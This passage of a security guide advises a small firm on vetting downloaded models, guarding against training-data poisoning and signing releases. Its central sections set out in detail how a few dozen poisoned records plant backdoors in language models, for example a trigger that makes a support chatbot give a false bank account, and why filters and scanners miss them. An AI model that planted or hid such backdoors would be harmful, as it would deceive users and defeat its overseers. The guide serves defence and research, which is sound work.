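Dynamic analysis avoids some of these problems by running the model and watching what it does to the computer. Digregorio and colleagues reasoned that a harmless model needs to read some files and use memory and processors, but shouldn't need to start other programs or contact unknown addresses. Their tool records a model's requests to the operating system during loading, training and use, and reports any that aren't expected at that stage. They tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier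 study, and observed no missed attacks or false alarms.

That is the best result of any of these tools, but it covers only attacks on the computer that runs the model. A model that gives harmful answers makes no unusual requests to the operating system. Mir2k's models would probably have looked normal too, because they only printed text, and the user had to run the command. Nobody knows for certain how many of the 77,974 real models were malicious, so "no missed attacks" applies only to those the team could identify. Malicious code may also activate only after a certain date or on a particular machine.

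A scanner's warning is a reason for the example firm to choose another model, since plenty are available. The firm should still complete all of its own checks after a clean result. It has little reason to buy a pickle scanner if it refuses pickle files.

### A rule for accepting models

Few developers seem to check where their models come from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 22% of the models in at least one project, and more than 5,000 code repositories mentioned a flagged model. Many of these models are probably harmless, since scanners raise false alarms, but none of the recurring code patterns that used them included a check of a model's origin. Some developers may check a model before it reaches their code, which this method could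 not detect.

The example firm changes its starting model perhaps twice a year, so it can afford to be strict. One engineer carries out these steps and the other approves the result:

1. **Publisher.** The engineer starts from the developer's own website and follows its link to the hub. Search results and trending lists are where impersonators compete. If the firm wants somebody else's modified version, it needs a reason to trust that person, and download counts are not one.
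2. **Exact revision.** A hub repository can change at any time, and loading a model by name normally fetches the newest version. The engineer records the long identifier of one revision and downloads only that. Somebody who had pinned one of Mir2k's original uploads would not have received the hostile template of 26 November, though the hidden program would have been in the file.
3. **Format.** The download job accepts safetensors weights and the few text files that go with them, and leaves out pickle and Python files. If the firm needs a GGUF file, an engineer makes one from the approved safetensors version, which usually takes minutes.
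4. **Remote code off.** The engineer searches the training scripts and the settings of the serving software for `trust_remote_code`, since either can switch it on. If a model won't load without it, the firm picks another model.
5. **Template and configuration.** Both engineers read the chat template, looking for fixed sentences, web addresses, commands and conditions that depend on what a user types. If the model is a modified version, they compare the template with the original developer's. They also look through the configuration file for names of other repositories.
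6. **Isolated first load.** An up-to-date loader opens the model on a disposable virtual machine like the one for datasets, with no credentials and no network connection. The engineer asks a dozen ordinary questions and looks for text that nobody requested. On such a machine, the flaw in transformers could not have fetched the attacker's code, and the failed attempt would probably have produced an error.
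7. **Private copy.** The control script copies the original files, not anything the virtual machine produced, into the firm's bucket with a manifest of their hashes. Training and serving machines load the model from there, with permission to read but not write.

The first model may take a day, mostly to set up the download job and the virtual machine. Later ones should take an hour or two. Storing a medium-sized model of 16 gigabytes with a large cloud provider costs less than a dollar a month, and the test machine costs a few dollars per model. The private copy also lets the firm retrain its chatbot if the publisher withdraws or changes the original.

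The rule needs a way to handle exceptions, or engineers will work around it. If a model exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it to safetensors on the disposable machine, without a network connection, and keep only the converted weights. The firm then takes the configuration and tokenizer from the original download, because hostile code could have altered any other file the machine produced. It could also have altered the weights, so the firm should convert models this way only if it already trusts the publisher. A model that needs remote code is harder to accept, because somebody has to read every Python file carefully, which can take days if the code is unfamiliar, and store the reviewed version with the firm's own code.

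As with datasets, the most likely failure is a quick experiment on a laptop that holds cloud credentials. In this case, an engineer follows the model's instructions and allows remote code to run. A shared test machine with no credentials lets engineers safely try any model within minutes. A model goes through the seven steps only if the firm decides to train it or make it available to customers.

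The same rule applies to adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves. Adapters come from the same hubs in the same formats as full models and can include their own templates and settings.

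## How little poisoned data can change a model, and can it be found?

The controls on packages, datasets and model files protect the machines that do the training, but they don't examine what the training teaches.

### How a few records create a hidden behaviour

During fine-tuning, the training program gives the model the customer's half of a record, compares the model's prediction with the agent's actual reply, and adjusts the weights to make that reply slightly more likely, whether or not it is correct. Suppose that 100 of the example firm's 20,000 records mention a hotel that doesn't exist, and that in each of them the agent says refunds go to a particular bank account. In all the other refund records, the money goes back to the guest's card. The hotel's name is the only reliable clue to which answer comes next, so the model learns to link the name to the bank account, and the name becomes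 a trigger.

The chatbot still answers ordinary refund questions correctly because it learned how from the ordinary records. The firm's few hundred test questions don't mention the invented hotel, so the test score hardly changes. An engineer would have to guess the hotel's name to see the behaviour.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two open-weight models to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. They used 1,000 invented alerts plus 100 malicious ones from a user named Alice that they had labelled benign. Both models then classified every malicious alert from Alice as benign. Their overall accuracy was 82.7%, up from 17% to 18% before fine-tuning, so a firm that checked only this score would have judged the new model an improvement.

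The demonstration is weaker than it looks because about 85% of the original alerts were benign. A model that called everything benign would have scored about as well as the poisoned models, which may have been doing just that. One of the two models scored 96% when trained on clean data, so comparing its poisoned version with its clean one would have exposed the problem.

### Backdoors, weaker models and biased answers

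Poisoning doesn't always involve a trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) separates backdoors from attacks that lower a model's overall performance, for example through wrong labels. The benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026) covers poison tied to a whole task, where the model inserts the attacker's content whenever it performs that task and behaves normally otherwise.

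| Damage | Example at the firm | Would ordinary tests show it? |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of quality | The chatbot gets worse at every kind of question | Yes, the score falls |
| Loss of safeguards | The chatbot helps with requests it used to refuse | Only if the tests include such requests |
| Biased answers | The chatbot names the same payment company whenever someone asks about card fees | Only if somebody reads many answers on that topic |
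| Backdoor | The chatbot gives out a false bank account when a message contains the trigger | No, unless a test happens to contain the trigger |

A loss of safeguards can be severe but is easy to measure. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 records, 2% of which were malicious and had no trigger. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 2.1% to 72.0% on a standard test. A firm can run the same test before and after training. Backdoors and biased answers are harder to find because the firm doesn't know which prompts would reveal them.

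### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Researchers had assumed so, which would make larger models impractical to poison because they train on more text.

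The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

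The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable breakdown. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. It had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the extra text did not weaken the poison's effect.

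A second experiment tested a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point of its original training, with poisoned data making up 0.1% to 5% of the mixture. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

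### Fine-tuning with 50 to 90 poisoned records

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what the example firm does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when three trigger words followed. The number of poisoned records the attack needed changed little as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 records. The model they examined in detail, trained with 100 poisoned records among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar-looking phrase, so someone who guessed almost the right words would usually have seen nothing wrong.

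The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, they used sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. At all three sizes, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned records.

A formula fitted to these runs gives the success rate as (2/n) raised to the power 0.9^b, where b is the number of poisoned records and n is the size of the set. For 80% success, it gives about 32 poisoned records in a set of 1,000 and 37 in a set of 100,000. The actual runs needed more, so the formula is a poor guide to the exact number. It does describe how little the size of the set matters, since a hundredfold increase in data requires only about five more poisoned records.

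Training settings mattered more than the size of the training set. About 20 poisoned records were enough for 80% success on GPT-3.5-turbo with the largest weight adjustments the team tried, while the smallest adjustments required 90. The order of the records also mattered. Later clean training mostly removed poison that came first, and poison that came last often failed if the adjustments shrank towards the end of training, as they commonly do. Poison worked best when spread evenly through the set, which is how training programs normally arrange it by shuffling the records.

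### What follows for a set of 20,000 records

The example firm should think about poisoned data as a number of records rather than a percentage. Between 50 and 90 records is less than 0.5% of its data, and one person could write that many in a day or two. Adding another 20,000 clean records would probably not make the firm noticeably safer.

Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write both the request and the reply and put them straight into the training set. A customer writes only half of a support record, so opening 90 support tickets would not necessarily let a customer control the chatbot. The team points out that there is less research on whether attackers can get into fine-tuning data than on whether they can poison public web pages.

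The behaviours were also simple. A model can already produce gibberish, write in German and comply with harmful requests, so the trigger only has to switch these behaviours on. Teaching a chatbot to give one false bank account may take more or fewer poisoned records. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, though earlier research that Souly and colleagues cite found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

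Training on clean data after the attack sometimes weakens a backdoor. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 extra records weakened it greatly, but those records showed the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, pairing German questions with English answers. A firm that doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write such records.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

The number of poisoned records needed isn't nearly constant for every kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models came to favour the target too. In this attack, the percentage of poisoned records mattered. A set with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 worked as well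 as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the poison. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the retrained model answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and none of the other users' questions.

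They attribute this to the first training set, where Michael's name and the number task always appeared together, so the model could not tell which of them went with the German influence. The clean lists had the same task without the name, which left the name as the only explanation. Similar experiments with bird names and with mislabelled images had the same result, so the effect is not limited to number lists.

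A firm therefore has to test the model trained on the final data mixture, and repeat the tests when the mixture changes, even if all the new records are clean. Training a test model on a new batch alone can't show that the batch is safe.

### What a human reviewer can find

The simplest defence is to read some of the records. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 records are poisoned and an engineer reads 200 chosen at random. Each poisoned record has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.99^100, or 37%. The sample therefore contains at least one poisoned record about 63% of the time.

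| Records in the set | Poisoned | Read at random | Chance of at least one in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 50 | 200 | 39% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 590 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 11,900 | 95% |

At half a minute each, 590 records take about five hours, which a small firm can manage before an important release. The 11,900 records in the last row would take about two and a half working weeks.

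These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a poisoned record on sight. Someone who knows the refund policy can easily spot a false bank account, but an engineer who doesn't know it may miss the mistake, so support staff make better reviewers. If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned records, the 63% falls to 39%.

The firm can improve its odds of catching poisoned records by sampling each contributor separately. Suppose all 100 poisoned records were among the 2,000 handled by one contractor. A sample of 60 from those 2,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned record. The earlier sample, which was more than three times as large, had a 63% chance.

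Sorting the data also helps, because a trigger has to recur for the model to learn it. An engineer can write a script that lists unusual phrases found in ten or more records, along with the replies that follow them. The same script can list every bank account, phone number and web address in the agents' replies. The work takes about half a day, and any account number that isn't the firm's own is worth checking. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that checks for odd word frequencies stop standard poisoning attacks, but the checks failed against Phantom Transfer. They are also likely to miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style.

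### Why filters miss well-written poison

Software that reads every record may miss poisoned ones, because they can look like ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who contributes conversations to a shared training set to extract other people's contributions. Besides ordinary questions and answers, the attacker submits records in which someone asks for a question on a certain topic and the reply is such a question. These records teach the model to recite questions from its training set.

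With about 5,000 clean records and 50 poisoned ones, one model reproduced 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. At the example firm, this could lead the chatbot to reveal one hotel's messages to another. Furukawa and Oprea then tried three programs that look for unusual text and an AI model that judged each record's quality and safety. The best program found 39% of the poisoned records, though nearly two-thirds of the records it flagged were clean, and the AI model found 4%.

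Two of their other results are more useful to the firm. The attack was much weaker when the attacker could write only the questions and a chatbot wrote the replies. With 100 poisoned records, the same model reproduced 3.5% of the questions instead of 8.4%. Leakage also fell when the model was trained to predict only the replies, not the questions. Many fine-tuning tools offer this as a setting, and it suits a chatbot that never needs to write customers' messages.

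Filtering may fail even with a full description of the attack. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, including an AI judge given such a description, with the target named, and a model that reworded every answer. None reliably removed the effect. In most of their tests, though, every record in the dataset was poisoned. A firm would normally face that only if it took a whole dataset from the attacker, which it can avoid.

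Selecting high-quality data doesn't solve the problem either. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) warns that detecting openly harmful content is not enough, because records without it can still weaken a model's safeguards. The example firm should use a filter to choose records for a person to read, but should not assume the rest are clean.

### Searching the finished model

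If poisoned data gets through, the firm might still find its effects in the trained model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each, to test how well this works. The defender could examine the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data, no clean copy of the model and no certainty that a backdoor existed.

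The simplest method was the most successful. The team took about 24,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each in turn to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated methods used the model's internal calculations to search for the trigger, but they never found it and instead found phrases that break any model's safeguards.

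The result overstates how well a defender would do in practice, because the team always put the true trigger on the list and a real defender can't be sure it is there. Checking 24,000 tokens against 150 prompts also means generating 3.6 million answers for one model, and a three-token trigger could be any of about 14 trillion phrases. The method can produce false alarms too. On one model that sorted requests into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative.

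Hughes and colleagues found a warning sign that is easier to check for. Backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to ten percentage points from those of matching clean models, while their other scores changed little. A firm could train a second model on only its most trusted records and compare the two models' TruthfulQA scores. A gap would be a reason to investigate, but ordinary differences in the data might also cause one.

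Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorised, then looks for phrases that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The method also depends on the poisoned examples sharing a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, in which only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

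### Comparing the model before and after training

The example firm has something that the defenders in ToxScreen lacked, which is a copy of the model from before its own training. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, use such a copy to look for biased answers that have no trigger:

1. The auditor gives both models the same prompts from 141 kinds of task and measures how differently they predict the next word.
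2. The auditor picks the three tasks with the largest differences, since fine-tuning has changed the model most there.
3. For each of these tasks, both models write 90 answers.
4. A program looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the new model's answers and in none of the old model's. Finding one counts as detection.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of them. It did better against effective attacks, catching 45 of the 53 that put the planted content in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Generating the 90 answers took about 2.3 minutes per task on a high-end GPU.

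The method depends on the poisoned task being on its list. When the team removed that task, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. It also doesn't look for backdoors activated by a trigger phrase, since its prompts would not contain the phrase.

### Rewriting the training records

Halloran and Bhatt propose having a second model rewrite each record before training, using similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five kinds of backdoor and four models, this cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the examples cut it to 40.2%. In a timed test on one GPU, the whole process took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7, and the rewritten data did not reduce the models' average scores on seven general tests. Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger, reducing Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 72.0% to 33.4%.

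An attack success rate of 30.7% is still far too high for a firm to rely on this defence. The attacks taught models to comply with harmful requests, which a rewriting model can recognise, but it cannot detect that a polite sentence about refunds contains the wrong bank account. It might also introduce mistakes into correct records. The experiments used a rewriting model that somebody had modified to remove its refusals, and a firm would have to vet such a model as carefully as its starting model.

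### Which of these a small firm could run

| Method | What it needs | Main result | Suitable for the example firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights, a suspected behaviour and a list of possible triggers | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | No. It takes millions of answers and an expert to interpret them |
| Trigger in the Haystack | Weights | Found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors | Perhaps once, on a new starting model |
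| Rewriting (Halloran and Bhatt) | All the records, a second model and trusted examples | Success cut from 74.6% to 30.7% | Easy to run, but a poor fit for factual support records |
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | Both models and a list of tasks | Found 45 of 53 successful attacks | Yes, in a simpler form |

The simpler form skips the search for suspicious tasks, because the firm already knows what its chatbot does. An engineer lists about 15 topics, such as refunds, cancellations and double bookings, and writes 30 questions on each. The starting model and the new model answer every question three times, and a script lists the phrases that recur only in the new model's answers. Many will be harmless, such as the name of the firm's product. A support agent reads the list and looks for unfamiliar companies, links, numbers and promises. From the second release onward, the firm can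 compare each new chatbot with the last approved one, which makes the list much shorter.

This should take a day to set up, then an hour or two of GPU time and an hour of reading for each release. Sun and colleagues didn't test this version, and it would miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contained the trigger. The engineer can make finding one a little more likely by adding questions that mention real hotels, staff and competitors. A question can sometimes expose a backdoor without containing the exact trigger. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, the trained trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of other US presidents also set off the behaviour.

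Checking customers' messages for triggers is less promising. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports that none of the ready-made prompt scanners it covers reliably detected triggers, and that detection was close to zero when the trigger was a common word such as "cool". Limiting what the chatbot's answers can do is more practical. The firm's booking software can block any answer that contains a bank account number, or a web address that isn't on an approved list. An engineer can add this rule in an afternoon. It works whatever the trigger is, but it doesn't catch bad advice in plain words.

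### Who may contribute, and how much

Poisoned data is hard to find once it is in the training set, so the firm gains most from controlling who can add records. Four kinds of input are exposed to poisoning. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, but no experiment has tested them as limits.

| Input | Who may contribute | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Named sites whose owners control the content; no wikis, forums or comment sections | Ten pages per site, all read by an employee |
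| Customer tickets and ratings | Hotels with a paid account; one of the firm's agents must have written the reply | Ten records per hotel in each training round |
| Contractors' labels | Named people with their own accounts, working on records the firm picks at random | Batches of up to 2,000; staff read 60 from each |
| Synthetic data | An approved model that the firm runs itself, with saved prompts | A tenth of the set at most, and none from outside |

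**Public web text** reaches the firm mostly through its starting model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, a common source of training data. A small firm can't check what a developer collected, so in practice it has to choose which developer to trust. The firm's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further training on the correct behaviour almost removed one from Pythia, but they cite other work in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models.

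**Customer tickets** are the input most open to strangers. With a cap of ten records per hotel, an attacker who needs 50 to 90 poisoned records would have to control five to nine paying accounts. Ten is still not a safe number. When Sun and colleagues pointed their detector at the right task, it found planted content in 15 of 36 models trained on only ten poisoned examples. The requirement that an agent writes every reply therefore matters more than the cap. It fails if agents paste in customers' text, or if the firm starts training on the chatbot's own conversations. A thumbs-up rating can flag a conversation for an employee to read, but it should never automatically add the conversation to the training set.

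Contractors can write both halves of a record, which makes them the closest match to the attacker in the experiments. Capping how many records each one handles can't stop them, because anyone who does a useful amount of work handles far more than 90. Random assignment keeps a contractor from choosing all the records on one subject. The firm can also give one record in ten to a second person and look into disagreements, which adds about 10% to the labelling bill. The second check fails if the two people work together or both copy their answers from the same AI model.

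**Synthetic data** is text that another model wrote, for example to cover questions that customers rarely ask. Phantom Transfer and the number lists show that such text can pass on a hidden preference that no reader would notice. The one-tenth cap should weaken an attack that depends on the percentage of poisoned data, but it can't be the main defence. In the number-list experiment, poisoned records made up less than 5% of the mixture that produced 72% German answers. The firm should generate its own examples and turn down ready-made collections from strangers, even if they look clean.

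All of these limits require each record to include its contributor's name. Changing the copying script to add the name takes an hour or two. If the firm later stops trusting a contributor, an engineer can remove all of that person's records and retrain the model without working out which ones were poisoned.

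## How can a firm show that its data and models are the ones it approved?

After support staff have read their samples of the training data and engineers have tested the new model, a week can pass before the files reach the server that customers use. Anyone with write access can change the files during that week. The firm therefore needs to confirm, at deployment, that the files are the ones it approved. The quickest control takes about an hour to set up, and the ones described later protect against intruders with more access.

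### A manifest for one release

Suppose the example firm is preparing release 7 of its chatbot. The control script that starts the pipeline's machines also calculates a hash for every file in the release and writes the results to a manifest. Part of it looks like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

| Entry | What it is | SHA-256 begins |
|---|---|---|
| data/train.jsonl | The 20,000 cleaned support records | 5c1e07b2 |
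| data/test-questions.jsonl | The held-back questions | 90fa4d13 |
| model/weights.safetensors | The new weights, 16 gigabytes | e27b6c58 |
| model/tokenizer.json | The vocabulary and splitting rules | 1d84f0a9 |
| model/chat-template.txt | The program that arranges a conversation | b36952ce |
| serving/system-prompt.txt | The standing instructions | 7f0ac841 |
| serving/image | The container image with the code that builds prompts and filters answers | c4d91e36 |

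*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a second guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single list, or manifest, for the whole collection of files, because files that engineers check separately can end up at different versions. Each file still has its own hash, so a computer can check several at once. A 2025 talk at SciPy, a scientific computing conference, extended the method from models to datasets, with everything in a single manifest.

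For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests also recording each source and its version, the amount of text and the processing steps. The example firm can record the export date, the number of records and the version of the cleaning script. These details help a reviewer, who can't interpret a hash but will notice if 20,000 records have become 20,090.

If one byte of the weights changes, deployment stops. The engineer doesn't need to find the change, because the remedy is to fetch the approved copy again.

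For support records, it is useful to know which record changed. The script can save a second list with one hash per record, which takes only about 1.3 megabytes for 20,000 records. If somebody edits record 14,207, comparing the saved list with a newly computed one identifies the change in seconds. If the edit happens before training, the control script does not start the run. If it happens afterwards, the model is unaffected, but the stored file is no longer reliable evidence of what the model was trained on.

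Harmless changes also alter a file's hash. Exporting the same records in a different order produces a new hash, and after a few false alarms people start updating the manifest without checking why the hash changed. The firm should keep the approved file and never regenerate it.

### Keeping the manifest away from the files

A manifest in the same folder as the files catches accidents, such as an interrupted download or an engineer saving over the wrong version. It gives little assurance against an intruder who can write to that folder:

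1. The intruder edits record 14,207 so that refunds go to another bank account.
2. The intruder runs an ordinary hashing program on the altered file.
3. The intruder pastes the new hash into the manifest.

The deployment check then compares the altered file with a hash of the altered file, and they match.

The manifest should therefore be kept where the credential for the files doesn't give write access. The example firm keeps its files in the bucket and can keep the manifest on GitHub, in a repository where any change needs the other engineer's approval. An intruder then has to take over both systems. After the March attack, LiteLLM similarly published the hashes of its audited releases for customers on its own website, which someone who had stolen only the company's PyPI credentials could not have edited.

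An even quicker safeguard is to hash the manifest itself, since it is also a file. An engineer can text the 64-character hash to the founder at each release, which takes a minute and creates a copy that nobody can alter with a cloud or GitHub credential. This only helps if somebody compares that copy with a fresh hash of the manifest.

### Storage that keeps old versions or refuses changes

A manifest can reveal a change but can't restore the original. Versioned storage keeps the previous copy whenever somebody overwrites or deletes a file. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all offer it as a setting an engineer can switch on in minutes. An intruder with a stolen credential can still add a bad version, but the good one survives unless that credential also permits deleting old versions. The training job and the build system don't need that permission.

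Storing ten releases of a 16-gigabyte model with a large provider costs about $4 a month. The bill grows unexpectedly if the training program repeatedly saves checkpoints under the same name, because a bucket with versioning keeps every copy. Checkpoints should go in a separate bucket without versioning.

Write-once storage goes further by blocking changes and deletion until a date the firm sets. AWS calls this Object Lock and offers two modes. In governance mode, an account with a special permission can lift the lock early. In compliance mode nobody can, including the owner of the cloud account, so a thief who steals the owner's credentials can't destroy the evidence. But if an engineer locks the wrong folder for ten years, the firm can't undo the mistake and has to pay for the storage until the lock expires.

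Compliance mode is a poor choice for the support records because they contain customers' messages, which a customer may have a legal right to have deleted. The firm can use governance mode for the records and compliance mode for the manifests, which contain no messages.

On AWS, the lock protects one version of a file, and someone with write access can still upload another version under the same name. A server that requests the file by name receives the newest version, so it would load the intruder's copy even though the approved one is still in the bucket. To prevent this, the server has to request the exact version or check the hash.

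### Signing the manifest

The next step is to sign the manifest. The signer keeps a private key and gives others the matching public key to check the signature. An intruder who rewrites the manifest can't produce a matching signature without the private key. The firm can therefore keep the signed manifest anywhere, even beside the files, as long as the server that checks it gets the public key from somewhere the intruder can't edit.

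*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models and data, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation. A separate signature file lists the hash of every file in the collection, which can include weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets. One signature covers the whole list, and the model files are left unchanged. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of model-signing, a free program that signs or checks a folder with a single command.

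Traditionally, an engineer creates a long-term key pair and signs every release with the private key, and each server stores the public key to check the signatures. This is simple and needs no outside service. But anyone who copies the private key can sign malicious files in the firm's name until the firm notices and replaces the public key on every server. A cloud key service reduces this risk by signing files on request without releasing the private key, though an attacker who gains permission to request signatures can still get malicious files signed.

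Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids a stored key by relying on a verified identity, much as the build system does when it gets a short-lived cloud token:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys on the engineer's computer.
2. The engineer logs in with a work account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to that account. It is valid for about ten minutes.
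4. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log called Rekor.
5. The program deletes the private key.

The certificate soon expires, but the log entry proves that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a model's signature against this log. The firm can also search the log for signatures in its name that none of its staff made. The log contains the engineer's email address and the time of signing, but not the model. A firm that doesn't want to publish those details can sign with a long-term key instead.

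The check must require one exact signing identity, because anyone with an email account can get a valid Sigstore signature. A server that accepts any valid signature would accept an intruder's. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* gives the full name of the one workflow that may sign LiteLLM's images and warns customers against matching it with a loose pattern.

For a firm of twelve people, Sigstore is usually the better choice because there is no key to lose. An engineer who did not train the model should sign it, so that the signature records a person's decision to approve the model. An automatic signature from a build system would prove only that the build system had run. The engineer should log in with a passkey and an account outside GitHub, so that control of GitHub isn't enough to sign a release.

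### What model hubs and cloud platforms check

Support for signed models is still uneven. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NGC was the first major hub to do so. On Hugging Face, publishers can upload a signature file alongside a model, but they don't have to.

If the firm's starting model is signed, an engineer can check the signature in a few minutes. A valid signature rules out tampering after the publisher signed the model, whether by the hub or by someone who broke into it. It doesn't expose an impersonator who signed a fake model with a genuine account, so the engineer has to learn from the developer's own website which identity to expect. If the model is unsigned, the firm can only pin the exact revision and start its own manifest on the day of the download.

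Cloud platforms focus on container images, and the tools for signing and checking those images aren't always compatible. LiteLLM notes that Google's Binary Authorization service checks signatures against a stored public key, so it can't verify keyless signatures. At deployment, AWS doesn't check signatures made with Sigstore's image-signing tool. Firms that use Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, can install a free controller that rejects unsigned images, but a firm with one or two servers rarely needs Kubernetes. None of these services checks a model file in a bucket, so the example firm has to add that check to its own deployment script, which takes an afternoon.

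### Linking the model to its ingredients

Even a signed manifest doesn't prove that the weights came from the data listed beside them. An engineer might try to test this by training again and comparing hashes, but the hashes would probably differ. GPUs can add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and small rounding differences spread through the weights. The firm therefore needs a provenance record from the time of training. For release 7, it would contain:

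- the hashes of the training data and of the starting model
- the identifier of the exact commit of the training code
- the hash of the container image, which fixes every installed package
- the hash of the settings file
- the name of the engineer who started the run, with the start and finish times
- the hash of the resulting weights

The control script should write this record, because it chose the inputs and runs outside the training machine. If the training job wrote its own record, a malicious package in that job could falsify it. Even then, the control script's record covers only what went into the machine and what came out, so it can't rule out that a package altered the data in memory. Setting this up takes about half a day, and later releases need no extra work. The method fails when an engineer trains a model by hand as a one-off and the firm deploys it.

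### Release 7 from start to finish

With all of these controls in place, a release goes as follows:

1. **Fix the inputs.** The control script saves the cleaned records and calculates their hashes. A support agent reads the samples, and the second engineer approves the data manifest on GitHub.
2. **Train.** The script copies the records and the starting model to the training machine and checks their hashes there. The job writes its result to a new folder.
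3. **Record.** The script calculates the hashes of the new weights straight away and writes the provenance record. CoSAI recommends making such a record as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication.
4. **Test and sign.** The second engineer runs the test questions, reads the changes to the system prompt and template, and signs the complete manifest, which includes the provenance record.
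5. **Store.** The script puts the release in the versioned bucket and locks the manifest. A copy of the signed manifest goes to GitHub.
6. **Deploy.** The server copies the release to its own disk and checks that copy just before loading it, which leaves no time for somebody to swap a file between the check and its use.

The deployment step checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the second engineer, that every file matches its hash, and that the folder contains no unlisted files. It must also read the current release number from a setting that only the cloud administrator can change. Without that number, an intruder could put back release 5, which has a genuine signature and perhaps a known flaw.

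| What somebody changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| One byte of the weights | The hash doesn't match, and the server keeps running release 6 |
| One support record before training | The script refuses to start the run |
| A file and its hash in the manifest | The signature is no longer valid |
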